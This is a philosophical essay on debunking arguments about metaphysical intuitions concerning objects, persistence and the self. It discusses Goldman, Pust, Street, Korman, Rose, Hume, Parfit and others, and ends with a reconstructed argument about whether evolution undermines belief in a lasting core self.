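In *Philosophical theory and intuitional evidence* (Goldman 2002), Goldman and Joel Pust argue that a person's intuition is evidence about her concept, which is a structure in her mind. If Jones won't call a quince an apple, whatever governs her use of the word "apple" presumably helped to cause her refusal, so the refusal is evidence about her concept. It is much less clear how facts about when statues persist could cause anyone's intuitions about statues.

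Goldman (2007), in *Philosophical Intuitions*, also points out that philosophers take imaginary cases as seriously as real ones, whereas scientists build expensive equipment to examine real things, which they wouldn't do if they could learn as much by consulting their intuitions. Goldman concludes that philosophers must be studying something different. However, mathematicians also work without laboratories, and it doesn't follow that they study only their own concepts.

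In *Cognitive Science for the Revisionary Metaphysician*, Rose cites Stephen Stich and Kevin Tobia's reply that for most of history nobody knew how perception worked either. People were still right to trust their eyes, but they could also check what they saw by touching it or asking someone else to look. You can check your intuition about the statue only against more intuitions.

### An argument that may defeat itself

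Pust later grew dissatisfied with the position he had defended with Goldman. Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions*, finds a single form of argument behind Goldman's doubts about metaphysics and Gilbert Harman's doubts about morality. Harman imagined that you see some children set fire to a cat and judge at once that they are doing something wrong. Your upbringing and values seem to explain your judgement, whether or not anything is really wrong. Applied to metaphysics, the argument goes roughly like this:

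1. Apart from beliefs about which judgements you make, you are justified in believing only what forms part of the best explanation of your making those judgements.
2. Claims about a certain metaphysical topic form no part of that explanation.
3. So you are not justified in believing any claims about that topic.

Here we need to explain why you judge that a chipped statue still exists. If statues can survive small changes, that would explain why the statue still exists, but it may have nothing to do with why you think it does. Goldman suggests that we judge objects and persons to persist because our minds apply rules of good continuation, much as we see a line that passes behind a post as one line.

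Pust objects that step 1 fails its own test. It isn't a report of anyone's judgements, so if it is true, we are justified in believing it only if its truth helps explain our judgements. But facts about justification seem to explain our judgements no better than facts about morality or statues do. Anyone who accepts step 1 therefore has reason to think that nobody is justified in accepting it.

Step 1 is also hard to argue for. Pust denies that it is obviously true or that it fits our intuitions about which beliefs are justified, because many of the beliefs that seem best justified, including some about morality and about what is possible, don't appear to pass its test. A debunker who defended step 1 on either ground would also be treating what seems true about justification as evidence of what is true about it, which step 1 forbids.

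Goldman has told Pust that he doesn't accept step 1. He has proposed the weaker claim that if we can fully explain an intuition without appealing to the fact it is about, we should presume that the intuition is mistaken. Pust thinks this faces the same problem. The problem seems less serious here, since a presumption can be overturned, but Goldman would have to say what overturns it for intuitions about justification and not for intuitions about statues.

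None of this shows that our intuitions about statues are reliable. Pust allows that some narrower class of intuitions might be bad evidence, as long as the argument against them doesn't apply equally to intuitions about justification.

### Did there have to be tigers?

Evolution might give a debunker what Pust asks for, if it gave us good reason to trust some kinds of judgement but not others. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, compares two explanations of why our ancestors came to make certain judgements about value. Suppose they tended to think they had a reason to help anyone who had helped them. On what Street calls the tracking account, this judgement was useful because it was true and knowing such truths was an advantage. On the adaptive link account, it was useful because it led them to return favours, which it would have done whether or not it was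 true.

Street compares value judgements with the mechanism that makes a Venus flytrap snap shut on an insect. The mechanism links a situation with a useful response, but the plant hasn't discovered a reason to close. Unlike a flytrap, people can reflect on their judgements, but Street argues that when we reflect on values, we always test some of our value judgements against others. If evolution has distorted most of them, the ones we use as tests are likely to be distorted too.

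Street prefers the adaptive link account because it doesn't require the assumption that there are independent truths about value, and its mechanism is much clearer. It also explains why we make these judgements and not others. Animals that have few young and depend on their neighbours would do well to value their children and return favours. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to tracking accounts fail, but acknowledges that most people have found them implausible.

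Street thinks judgements about fires, predators and cliffs differ from moral judgements, because we can explain why they were useful only by supposing there really were fires that could burn our ancestors, predators that could eat them and cliffs they could fall off. Almost all philosophers who write about morality agree, so they think evolution supports our beliefs about ordinary objects.

### Running from the furry part of a trog

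Korman disagrees in *Debunking Arguments in Metaethics and Metaphysics*. He imagines creatures called troglodytes, who divide the world into objects differently from us. When they see a dog beside a tree, they believe in the dog, the trunk and the branches, but not that the trunk and branches make up a further object, a tree. They do believe that the dog and the trunk make up a single object, a "trog".

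Troglodytes know that the branches are attached to the trunk and that the dog isn't. If the dog is vicious, they run from it and ignore the tree. They might say that only the furry part of the trog is dangerous.

If there are no trogs, the troglodytes are wrong about which objects exist. But they survive as well as we do, because they share our expectations about what will move and what will bite. Korman calls this reliable misrepresentation, meaning that their beliefs are false but vary dependably with differences that matter. We may do something similar when we see the space between two chairs as empty. It is full of air, but the mistake is harmless because we can walk through air.

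We could be making the same sort of mistake about trees. Perhaps there are trogs and no trees, or only atoms that don't make up any larger object, some of them "arranged treewise", as philosophers put it. In either case, you would have reason to step aside if what looks like a tree were falling towards you.

Korman then applies Street's comparison to objects. Perhaps dividing matter into dogs and trees helped our ancestors just because this made matter's movements easier to predict, or perhaps it helped because matter really does divide that way. The first explanation assumes less, because it doesn't require real dogs and trees. It also explains why we don't think about trogs, since we have no use for tracking a dog and a trunk together. Suppose we discovered that some of our ancestors did think about trogs and left fewer descendants. We might guess that thinking about trogs was slow or took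 too much brainpower. It would be strange to say that they left fewer descendants because there are no trogs.

This is a good answer to Street, but it applies only to beliefs about how matter divides into objects. Troglodytes agree with us about where the solid matter is, which parts of it are attached, and which parts have teeth. Anyone who was often wrong about these things wouldn't survive long, so our survival is still some evidence that we are right about them.

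Korman also assumes that a tree would be distinct from the atoms arranged treewise. Someone who thinks the tree just is those atoms will say that if the atoms are there, so is the tree, and there is nothing further for us to be wrong about.

### Relying on the beliefs under attack

Korman argues that we should still believe in trees. Suppose a physicist knows that a certain particle appears whether one smaller particle hits a target or two hit it at once. If she sees only the result, she should assume that one hit it, because that explanation is simpler. But if she also saw two arrive, she should accept the explanation that involves two. Similarly, if you knew only that you were having certain experiences, you could explain them by atoms alone. But you have also seen trees, and you can see that they are able to affect your eyes, so you should conclude that trees help to cause your experiences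 of trees.

The physicist presumably has independent evidence that her instruments work, but you have no independent way to check that you are seeing trees and not just atoms arranged treewise. Korman says you are *bootstrapping*, which means arguing that a source is reliable using only evidence from that source.

He admits that bootstrapping looks like cheating. But he thinks we have to rely on some sources unchecked, as we do with eyesight, because each check would use another source that also needs checking.

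The philosopher Trenton Merricks argues that you should stop trusting your experiences of statues once you realize that you would have them even if there were only atoms arranged statuewise. He compares this to visiting the Emerald City and learning that your glasses have green lenses. Korman replies that anyone who believes in statues should think that if there were no statue in the square, the atoms wouldn't be there in the shape of a statue either. There would probably just be an empty plinth, and you wouldn't think you saw a statue on it.

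However, Korman doesn't let everyone bootstrap. If you admit that statues play no part in explaining your belief in them, you have already lost your right to the belief, so you can't use it to show that you would have noticed if the statue had been missing. He proposes that you are justified in believing something only if you meet at least one of these conditions:

- You don't withhold belief that the fact explains your belief, or that your belief explains the fact.
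- You base the belief on other beliefs that support it, and you don't withhold belief that *those* have such a connection with the facts they are about.

Withholding belief in a claim means considering it and deciding not to accept it. A small child who has never thought about her own beliefs isn't withholding anything, so she can be justified in believing that there is an apple in front of her. Korman allows a belief to explain a fact because of cases like his dog's name, which is Emmylou because he believed it was. The condition about supporting beliefs allows for your belief that the sun will rise tomorrow.

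The troglodytes satisfy the conditions of Korman's defence as well as we do. They can say that they have seen trogs, that trogs have mass and volume, and that trogs therefore help to cause their experiences. So even if bootstrapping entitles you to go on believing in trees, it equally entitles a troglodyte to go on believing in trogs, and it gives you no argument against them. If you then learned that a slightly different visual system would have made you a troglodyte, you might reasonably become less sure about trees.

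Korman accepts that his conditions aren't enough. He thinks the explanation connecting our beliefs with the facts must also be of the right kind, and that defenders of ordinary objects will find it hard to show that it is. A tree might help cause your experience without affecting whether you experience it as a tree or as part of a trog.

According to Osborne's *Debunking Rationalist Defenses of Common-Sense Ontology* (2015), Korman's own solution is that we can grasp by intuition which things make up a larger object. But then Korman has to explain to Goldman how an intuition could be connected with such facts.

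### Can a rock survive a hammer?

Debunkers have a stronger case if they can show that an intuition depends on a mistake. David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer try to show this for intuitions about objects. They think people see purposes throughout nature, including in things that have none.

In *Persistence Through Function Preservation*, Rose asks whether ordinary people think a rock could survive being smashed. In one of his stories, a hiker named John finds a glowing rock. Tiny organisms inside it feed on its minerals, but they can't reach those deep in the middle, so they are starting to die and the rock is fading. John smashes the rock into three pieces with a hammer. In one version, the organisms can then reach the minerals, and the pieces glow again. In the other, the organisms go on dying, and the pieces turn black. People thought the rock had survived if the pieces glowed again, but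 not if they turned black.

Rose also compared four versions of the story, in which the rock was either slightly dented or completely pulverized, and either kept providing minerals for the organisms or stopped. Whether the rock still fed the organisms strongly affected whether people thought it had survived. Rose found no effect of how badly it was damaged, though you might expect people to think a rock could survive a dent but not pulverization.

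People are also more inclined to say that something persists when it improves, as they did with Phineas. Rose, Schaffer and Tobia (2020), in *Folk teleology drives persistence judgments*, compared the effects of purpose and improvement in four studies and found that purpose, not improvement, directly caused people's judgements.

Why would a rock's purpose matter to anyone? Rose points to research in which children said that clouds are "for raining" and that rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them. Even professional scientists tend to accept explanations like these when they have to answer quickly. When Rose repeated the experiment with the smashed rock, he also asked participants how far they agreed that nature is driven to preserve living things. In his statistical model, this belief caused their intuitions about whether the rock had survived. (The model is weaker evidence than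 an experiment would be, because Rose didn't change anyone's beliefs about nature, and he measured those beliefs with only one statement.)

Rose argues that we should normally give some weight to common sense, but that our intuitions about persistence no longer deserve any. Scientists long ago gave up the idea that rocks and clouds have purposes. If those intuitions come from that idea, a metaphysician whose theory conflicts with them can explain how people went wrong, and needn't count the conflict against the theory.

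Daniel Korman and Chad Carmichael made two objections to Rose and Schaffer's earlier studies of when several things make up a new object. In one study, a man glues together some unfamiliar objects called gollywags. People were more willing to say that he had made a new object if he then sat on them all day and cured his sore back. In another, he glues some mice together, and people were more willing to count them as one object if the mice turned out to be good at finding bombs.

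Korman and Carmichael say that people can answer this way without believing in a purposeful universe. In the versions with a purpose, someone meant to make something, and it is sensible to consider the maker's intentions when deciding whether they have made an object.

Rose replies that this can't explain the story about the glowing rock. Nobody made the rock, and John presumably smashed it with the same aims in both versions, but people still gave different answers. His reply seems right, although he admits he didn't measure what participants thought John intended. He adds that his explanation is simpler because it covers both composition and persistence. But people may judge these in different ways, in which case Korman and Carmichael could be right about the mice and Rose about the rock.

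Korman and Carmichael's other objection is that participants may have thought the question over and talked themselves out of their first reaction, in which case they didn't report their intuitions. Rose thinks this unlikely because overriding a first reaction takes effort. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but it is tempting to say 10. Most people who take a short test made up of such puzzles give the tempting answer at least once.

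People probably answer many questions without much thought, but they may also not understand questions about persistence as metaphysicians do. Someone who says that the rock "survived" may mean only that it still glows, just as someone who says that a patient is "still Jim" may mean that he hasn't changed much. If so, there is nothing to debunk, because these answers don't conflict with any theory of persistence.

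Even if participants did mean that it was literally the same rock, Rose's results cast doubt only on the intuitions that purpose affects. If you watch a pebble lie on a table for a minute, you will think it is the same pebble at the end, probably without needing to think it has a purpose. If so, giving up a mistaken belief about purposes wouldn't change your belief about the pebble.

### Why we see chairs

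Osborne summarizes a similar case that Sarah-Jane Leslie makes about natural kinds. Many philosophers find it intuitive that kinds such as water and tigers have hidden essences, as Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued. Leslie traces this intuition to beliefs that children have by the age of four. Even two-year-olds tend to predict a thing's properties from the kind they think it belongs to, not from how it looks. Leslie argues that these beliefs conflict with what biologists and chemists have found, and that Kripke and Putnam's view seems right to us because of a deep bias, not any special insight into nature.

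Much of this argument rests on biology and chemistry. If the members of a species share no hidden essence, the intuition that they do is wrong, wherever it came from. Leslie's account of its origin is still useful because defenders of the intuition may ask how so many of us could be mistaken, and her account could help explain that.

Osborne wants to debunk our beliefs about which objects exist without first showing that those beliefs are false. The image on your retina is flat, and infinitely many three-dimensional scenes could have produced it. Your visual system has to guess which scene is in front of you and which features belong to the same object.

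Experiments have shown that we tend to group things if they are close to each other, similar, or inside the same region, and that we find it easier to perceive objects that seem to form a familiar working pair. The legs, seat and back of a chair meet most of these conditions, while a dog and a tree trunk, which would together make up a "trog", meet hardly any. Osborne argues that familiarity and usefulness have nothing to do with whether some things really make up a further object. So we would see chairs and not trogs regardless of which objects really exist.

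One could answer that some of these clues do matter. Perhaps the parts of a chair make up an object partly because they are close together, and our eyes have evolved to notice this. Osborne replies that our eyes would work in the same way if universalism were true. Universalists think that any things make up a further object, so there is an object made up of your nose and the moon. On their view, we notice only the objects that are useful to us. But if universalism is true, there are chairs too, so our belief in chairs is true and we are wrong only when we deny that there are objects like the one made up of your nose and the moon.

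Osborne's conclusion also seems to depend less on the experiments than one would expect. Osborne says that observation couldn't settle whether atoms arranged chairwise make up a chair, and that eyesight is therefore unlikely to be sensitive to whether they do. If this is right, we could have worked out this limit of eyesight before anyone studied vision. Baras makes the same point about morality.

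The experiments do give a detailed alternative to Korman's claim that we grasp these facts by intuition. Osborne concedes the experiments don't rule out such intuition, but thinks we don't need to posit a mysterious ability when we can already explain why people believe in chairs.

### How far does debunking spread?

Osborne denies that this leads to scepticism about everything, or even about all theories of objects. The argument is supposed to threaten only theories that rest on common sense. Universalists, for instance, can argue for their view in other ways.

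One of the universalists' arguments is about vagueness. If only some collections of things make up an object, then as you put a chair together, there must be an exact moment when the chair comes into existence, because nothing can half exist. But it seems absurd that one more turn of a screw could bring a new object into the world. They conclude that the parts made up an object all along.

But the sense that it is absurd is itself an intuition, and Goldman offers to explain such intuitions too. He thinks gradual series puzzle us because we sort things into all-or-nothing categories and also tend to put things that differ only slightly into the same category. If having a psychological explanation for the intuition that there are no trogs is a reason to discount it, it is hard to see why we should trust the intuition about the screw.

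The preference for simple theories raises a similar problem. Debunkers favour explanations without trees partly because those explanations assume less. But preferring simple explanations could have saved our ancestors time and effort even if the world isn't simple. Scientists can defend this preference by pointing to simple theories that made successful predictions. Debunkers can't use that defence here, because people who believe in trees, trogs or only atoms all make the same predictions.

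Harper, in *Philosophical Intuitions and the Need for an Explanation*, tries to keep the problem from spreading to the debunker's own principles. Harper accepts step 1 of the argument that Pust says defeats itself. A debunker needs intuitions about justification to support this step, but can treat them as evidence about the *concept* of justification. That concept helps cause the intuitions, so they pass the test. Intuitions about what the world is ultimately made of don't pass, because we can explain them without mentioning what it is made of. So the debunker uses one sort of intuition against another, which is not self-defeating.

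The drawback of this reply is that it makes step 1 a claim about what some people mean by "justified". Harper admits that people whose concept of justification allows for metaphysical intuitions are, by that concept, justified in using them. Harper can only encourage them to change their concept, and points out that scientists have had great success by inferring whatever best explains their data. That success shows that such inference is a good way to form beliefs, but step 1 requires it to be the only way.

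Some philosophers would welcome wider doubts about metaphysical intuitions. Ladyman, Ross and colleagues (2007) hold in *Every Thing Must Go* that giving weight to these intuitions ignores how strange physics has shown the universe to be and what evolutionary theory implies about our minds. If they are right, much of metaphysics lacks good evidence, including the theories that debunkers prefer.

Debunkers can avoid Pust's objection by claiming less. When a visitor to the Emerald City learns that her glasses have green lenses, she can stop trusting her eyes about what is green without a general theory of justification. Likewise, if you learned that your intuition that a smashed rock survived came only from a belief that rocks have purposes, you could discount that intuition and keep your others. This kind of debunking seems legitimate in metaphysics, but it has to proceed one intuition at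 a time, with evidence about where each comes from.

Debunking also doesn't tell us what to believe instead. If we can't trust our intuitions about which things make up an object, we should suspend judgement both about whether there are trees and about whether there are only atoms.

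## Does the evolutionary story undermine belief in a core self?

The best-known attempt to explain away belief in an unchanging self predates the theory of natural selection by more than a century. In *Of personal identity*, Hume asks why we so readily suppose that we have an "invariable and uninterrupted existence" from birth to death. When he looked for such an existence in his own mind, he found only particular perceptions, such as heat, shade, hatred or pleasure, none of which lasts long. If experience hasn't shown us an unchanging self, something else must make us believe in one, and Hume thinks it is a mistake we also make about rocks, ships and trees.

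### From rocks to persons

Hume thinks the mistake comes from confusing two distinct ideas. One is of a single thing that goes on for a while without changing. The other is of several things that follow each other and are closely related, for instance because each resembles or causes the next. He thinks having either idea feels almost the same, because the mind moves along a closely related series as smoothly as it would go on looking at one thing. So we take the series for one unchanging thing, and when we notice the changes, we invent a soul or a substance to hide them. People who don't go that far still tend to imagine "something unknown and mysterious" that connects the parts, which sounds a lot like the placeholder essence that psychologists described some 250 years later.

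Hume supports this with four comparison cases. In the first, a mass of matter gains or loses a tiny part. Strictly speaking, it is now a different mass, but we hardly notice the change and call it the same. What counts as tiny depends on the size of the whole, so a planet could lose a mountain and we would still call it the same planet. In the second, a large part of something changes, but so slowly that we never notice an interruption. In the third, repairs have replaced much of a ship, but we still call it the same ship because its parts serve the same purpose as before. The fourth is plants and animals, whose parts also depend on each other. A large oak may contain no particle of the sapling it grew from, but we don't doubt it is the same oak.

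Hume thinks that in each case something makes it easy for our thoughts to pass from the earlier thing to the later one, and we mistake this ease for sameness. He applies the same explanation to minds. Memories resemble the experiences they recall, and one thought causes another, so our thoughts pass easily along a person's mental life, as they do along the history of the oak.

Collier finds some support for this in experiments by Geoffrey Hall, who showed people photographs of unfamiliar objects whose parts changed until none of the originals remained. When the changes were gradual, people were more likely to say that the object had survived. This confirms Hume's description of when we judge that things persist. It is weaker evidence for his explanation, since people may think, perhaps rightly, that an object can survive the gradual replacement of its parts.

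Hume's explanation already has the form of a debunking argument. How smoothly we think about a series of perceptions depends on how closely they are related, not on whether something unchanging underlies them, so we would believe in an unchanging self whether or not we had one.

### Did Hume confuse change with replacement?

In 1955 the philosopher Terence Penelhum accused Hume of an "elementary error". He argued that one person can consist of many perceptions, just as one tune consists of many notes. He also pointed out that a thing can change and remain numerically the same. Part of knowing what "house" means is knowing which changes a house can survive, and a new roof is one of them. If Penelhum is right, we make no mistake about the oak, so Hume has no error to explain.

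Collier replies that Hume was only trying to explain why ordinary people think that something in them never changes, not proposing a standard for when a person is the same. As some evidence that people do think this, Collier cites Troll and Skaff's interviews with old people, in which a woman of 103 said, "My core has stayed the same. Everything else has changed." Collier adds that when Hume calls the identity of a mind "fictitious", he means that belief in it goes beyond the evidence, not that anyone has shown it to be false.

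This defence fits Hume's project better than it fits some of his statements. He says that adding even a very small part to a mass of matter "absolutely destroys the identity of the whole, strictly speaking". He seems to be stating his own view rather than reporting what untrained people believe, since his point is that they don't notice. So he probably held the strict standard that Penelhum objected to, as well as trying to explain a belief.

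Stone (1981), in *Hume on Identity*, defends the strict standard. A house can exist as a whole at a single moment because all its parts can be there at once, but a tune can't, because its notes sound at different times. Stone accepts that we can count six notes as one tune, but says this doesn't make anything last from the first note to the sixth. If a person is only a series of perceptions, then nothing in that series persists either. But Stone sees that this argument may prove too much. If every change divides a thing into separate stages, then growing a day older should divide it too, and even Hume's unchanging object would be a series of different things.

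Penelhum's objection defends belief in continuity but not belief in a core. Hume offers a way to separate the two when he compares the mind to a republic, which can replace its members, its laws and even its constitution. He says that a person can likewise change in "character and disposition" without losing his identity, because a chain of causes connects the earlier person with the later one. If this connection is enough for identity, the woman in the class photograph can still be the girl, and Hume's explanation counts only against the belief that something in her has never changed.

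### Parfit on what evolution can and can't show

Hume explained the belief by how the imagination works but didn't ask why it works that way. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers what would follow if natural selection were part of the answer, though his subject is our special concern for our own futures. Some philosophers think that if reductionism is true, we have no reason for this concern. Parfit notes that we would still have it, because animals without it would have been more likely to die before passing on their genes. Hard thinking might "stun" the concern for a while, but it would soon come back.

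Parfit then says that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude neither supports nor undermines the claim that the attitude is justified. He allows one exception. If someone argues that this concern is probably justified because we all have it, the evolutionary explanation undermines that argument, since we would all have the concern even if it were not justified. Whether it is justified remains an open question.

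Parfit doesn't apply this to belief in a core, and extending it takes some care. Concern can be justified or unjustified, but it can't be true or false. The exception also does more damage in some cases than in others. Parfit has plenty of other arguments about self-concern, and he ends up thinking that one can reasonably claim or deny that reductionism leaves us with no reason for it. If nearly all the evidence for a core is that people find the idea natural, then taking that evidence away leaves very little. (As an appeal to what everyone believes, it was never strong, since lay Tibetans tend to say that they have no core.)

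Struhl (2020), in *What Kind of an Illusion is the Illusion of Self*, applies an evolutionary explanation to the self, and includes an unchanging "essential core" among the things people believe in. Struhl thinks the illusion of a self helped our ancestors by binding together otherwise fragmented experiences and making it easier to plan. It may also have had social benefits. Struhl quotes the writer Robert Wright, who suggests that our ancestors gained from convincing others that they were consistent and in control of themselves, and were more convincing if they believed it.

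Struhl first argues on Buddhist grounds that the self is an illusion. He reasons that everything we can find in a person keeps changing and each mental state comes from earlier ones, so we don't need a further thing to hold the series together. He doesn't infer the illusion from the evolutionary story, which he uses later to explain why belief in a self persists despite these arguments.

But it is unclear which belief Struhl has explained. The self he describes has nine features, including being an agent, being the subject of experiences and being separate from other people. To trust a hunter to share his catch next week, his companions must think that he will still be around and that he keeps his word, but they needn't think that anything in him has been the same since he was born. The philosopher Evan Thompson has made a related objection to Wright and others who use science to defend Buddhism.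 According to the Publishers Weekly review of his book *Why I Am Not a Buddhist*, he argues that "the self as a personal essence" is only one way to understand the self.

In the Lion's Roar interview *Why Buddhism is True*, Wright makes his one suggestion directly about essences, that it is useful to see an enemy as having the essence of a bad person. This would explain why we believe in bad cores, but people mostly believe in good ones. In unpublished experiments by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara, people also became less biased against members of another group when they thought about those people's true selves.

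### The hopeful phantasm

Some psychologists who study the true self have also taken a position on whether it exists. In *The True Self*, a review of the experiments, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman conclude that the true self is "posited rather than observed" and call it "a hopeful phantasm". They argue that what people include in someone's true self depends on what those people value themselves. Liberals and conservatives, for example, disagree about whether a man's homosexual desires belong to it. They also argue that evidence seems to make little difference, since people will say that a miserable scoundrel is good deep down whatever he does. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman allow that the belief may be a useful fiction.

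Neither ground is enough to show that there is no true self. If two people disagree about what is in a locked box, at least one of them is wrong, but the box may still contain something. Scientists also had good reason to posit atoms long before anyone could observe one, because atoms explained chemical reactions and experiments could have counted against them. The true self has not been observed and is not needed to explain how people behave, and these two facts together count against it.

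I think the same review contains better evidence, though presented for another purpose. People judge that nations, rock bands, universities, scientific papers and even conferences keep more of their identity when they improve than when they get worse. They judge the same way when a neglectful father becomes a caring one, but presumably no conference has a hidden core that was good all along. So this way of judging doesn't depend on there being a core, and it would probably make reformed fathers seem good deep down even if they had no cores either.

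In *Nina Strohminger's response*, Strohminger says that the journal's editor insisted on the phantasm passage. All three authors would have preferred to take no view, although she is now glad they took one. She is also open to a more modest kind of true self, which Brent Strickland had proposed. International Cognition & Culture Institute's *Is there really no such thing as the true self?* explains the idea using the example of the Vikings, who thought that lightning was bolts thrown by Thor. They were wrong about what lightning is, but their word for it still referred to lightning. Similarly, perhaps "true self" refers to those desires, some of them unconscious, that aim at a meaningful life. As evidence that people have such desires, the article mentions a nurse who cared for the dying and often heard them regret working too much and seeing too little of their friends.

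If this proposal is right, people have true selves but are mistaken in thinking that those selves never change. A man who wishes on his deathbed that he had seen more of his friends may not have cared about friendship at twenty. The proposal therefore keeps the true self but gives up its permanence, which is the feature that matters most here.

### The Cure and The School

The tendency to see good changes as revealing a true self may also distort the cases that philosophers use as evidence. In *What Matters in Psychological Continuity?*, Greene and Sullivan discuss Jeff McMahan's case The Cure. You are twenty and have a disease that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more good years, which together would be better than your entire life without it. But it would also erase all your memories and radically change your character and values. McMahan expects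 most of us to have doubts about taking it, at least from self-interest, and many of us to be strongly opposed. He concludes that we care more about keeping our memories and personality than about gaining a good future that is cut off from them.

Greene and Sullivan compare this case with one of their own, The School. You are eighteen, from a working-class family, and an elite university far from home offers you a full scholarship. Over the next five years, studying there will change your personality, desires and values quickly and permanently. Few of us would see this as anything like death. Greene and Sullivan think we react differently to the two cases because one change involves illness and the other looks like an improvement. They consider this a bias, since whether you persist can't depend on that difference.

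The bias may well be real, but these two cases don't isolate it. The Cure erases every memory at once, whereas the student will remember her childhood and can call her parents. A fairer comparison would give the student total amnesia too, and I suspect many people would then turn the scholarship down. McMahan's question is also about what it makes sense to want for yourself, and someone could refuse the treatment while believing she would still exist after it.

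If the intuition about The Cure is unreliable, that mainly threatens theories on which memory and character are what matter in survival, not belief in a core self. Drawing on Tibetan meditation, Greene and Sullivan suggest that what matters may be a latent form of experience that changes less than our thoughts and personalities do. So removing a bias doesn't always weaken belief in something lasting, although their suggestion needs its own support.

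An abstract for a philosophy conference in July, AAP (2026), gives a more sweeping debunking argument against two intuitions about what makes something one object: that it must have enough unity, and that it ends where it meets unoccupied space. According to the abstract, we have these intuitions only because of evolution, so we should be less confident in them. But without evolution we would have no beliefs at all, including the true ones.

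### The argument in steps

Put together from these sources, the strongest argument against a belief about persons seems to be this:

1. The best explanation of why people hold the belief consists of natural selection, the side effects of selection, learning, or some mixture of these.
2. That explanation doesn't involve the facts the belief is about. They neither helped to produce the belief nor made it useful, and nothing else in the explanation gives us a reason to accept them.
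3. People have no good evidence for the belief apart from finding it natural.
4. Anyone who learns that 1 to 3 are true should stop treating the naturalness of the belief as evidence for it.
5. So anyone who learns this should suspend judgement about whether the belief is true.

None of these writers states the argument in this form. Step 2 extends Street's comparison from values to persons. Step 3 generalizes claims about the self made by Hume and by Strohminger and colleagues. Step 4 adapts Korman and Locke's claim that a belief loses its justification when you learn that you don't hold it for any reason connected with its truth. The arrangement of the steps and the two applications that follow are reconstructions.

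Step 1 is empirical. Step 2 is partly empirical, because we have to know what the explanation is before we can see what it involves. Step 3 depends on the other evidence available, which may include philosophical arguments as well as observations. Step 4 is a claim about justification that no experiment could establish, and philosophers who think that only unsafe or insensitive beliefs lose their justification would reject it.

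### Was there anybody to keep track of?

Step 1 is fairly secure for the belief in continuity, because infants and many other animals keep track of individuals, and it is easy to see why this was useful. We don't know how much of the belief is inherited and how much each child learns, but the argument works either way.

The argument seems to fail at step 2. Remembering who cheated you helps only if the cheat may come back, as the simple model of reciprocity assumes. If an unrelated stranger replaced each person in the village every night, nobody would gain by remembering yesterday's favours, and selection couldn't have favoured people who did. Keeping track of people is therefore useful only if there is something to keep track of.

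That something need only be an organism with fairly stable dispositions. If your neighbour Nadia is an organism that lives for eighty years and tends to return favours, it is useful to remember her. Biologists already believe in such organisms, so anyone who offers an evolutionary explanation of our beliefs can hardly doubt that organisms persist. Whether Nadia is the organism or only has one is a further question. *Another Argument for Animalism* argues that she is the organism, because if you aren't an animal, then presumably neither were your parents, their parents, or any of your earlier ancestors, which conflicts with the theory of evolution. McGinn also thinks that "I" refers to something biological.

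A series of stages would explain the belief's usefulness just as well. Suppose that no lasting Nadia exists, only a series of momentary Nadias, each causing the next and passing on nearly all her traits. On Monday one of them fails to return your ladder. On Tuesday you wisely refuse to lend your drill to a later one, who didn't keep the ladder but has inherited the unwillingness to return things. Every favour, every loss and the number of her children would be the same if there were one lasting Nadia. Selection would therefore have produced the same habit of keeping track of people, and belief in a lasting Nadia could be another useful misrepresentation, like the troglodytes' belief in trogs.

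Siderits (2021), in *Born Believers?*, uses an everyday example to argue that a series of mental events can explain what seems to require a lasting self. He sees a mango at a market, remembers the pleasure of eating his first one years ago, and wants to buy it. He can describe this without assuming, as seems necessary, that one "I" had both experiences. On this description, the sight of the mango set off a trace left by an earlier taste in the series of mental events that belongs to "this brain and body", and the trace caused a desire. This leaves out a lasting self but still mentions a brain and a body that have existed for years. To leave those out as well, he would have to treat them as series too.

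If Penelhum is right about tunes, a person can be a series of stages, and the woman in the photograph example is the same person as the girl because both belong to one series. Belief in continuity would then be true whether or not people are such series. If Stone is right, a series isn't a lasting thing, and the belief would be false unless something more than the stages exists. Nobody seems to have asked ordinary people whether they think a person exists as a whole at every moment, and most have probably never considered it. When the woman says "That's me", she seems to be claiming only that she is the same person as the girl, without any theory of how a person exists over time.

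The evolutionary argument doesn't undermine belief in continuity as most people hold it. It may undermine the more demanding belief that a person is wholly present at every moment, because nothing in the evolutionary explanation favours that belief over the view that a person is a series of stages. But the same is true of beliefs about oaks and ladders, so this isn't a special problem for persons.

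The evolutionary support for our judgements is also limited to cases like those our ancestors met. If a machine had replaced Nadia overnight with an exact duplicate, you could have predicted the duplicate's behaviour equally well from what you knew about Nadia. Our ancestors never met duplicates, so selection could not favour people who judged such cases correctly.

### Does anything in the explanation need a core?

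The first step is much less secure for belief in a core, because nobody knows where the belief comes from. Struhl thinks that selection built the sense of self into our brains. Siderits doubts this because many brain systems would have to cooperate to produce such a sense, which makes it hard to see how a single inherited feature could be responsible, and because brains can shift functions from a damaged region to another one. He finds it more plausible that we inherited simpler abilities, such as noticing smiling faces and following another person's gaze, and that cultures that taught children to think of themselves as selves did better than those that didn't.

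The debunker doesn't have to settle this dispute, because each explanation works equally well if nobody has a core. A culture could prosper by teaching that everyone has a lasting self whether or not anyone has one. If people believe in a core because built-in features come to mind first, this requires only a certain kind of memory. If they mistake an unchanging mental label for an unchanging thing, this requires only the label. If the belief was useful because people change slowly, its usefulness required only slow change. We can therefore accept step 2 without knowing which explanation is right. We can't rule out an explanation that nobody has thought of yet, but that is true of most beliefs.

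One way a core self might still help explain our belief in it is that we are directly aware of it. Hume reports no such awareness, and says that he can't argue with anyone who claims to have it. But introspection could at most show you a self that exists now. To know that it was already there when you were eight, you would have to compare it with what was there then, which requires memory. If you remember your school photograph being taken, you know that you were there, and perhaps how the bench felt, but you can't tell from this that some part of you has stayed the same since.

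The other is that biology supplies a core of its own, the genome. A person's genome is hidden, changes very little, and helps to cause many of her traits, including the stable ones that make her worth keeping track of. But identical twins have almost the same genome and are two people, so it can't be what makes someone the particular person she is. It also isn't much like what people describe as who someone is deep down, which is mostly a matter of goodness. And keeping track of people would have been just as useful if their stable traits had come entirely from their upbringing.

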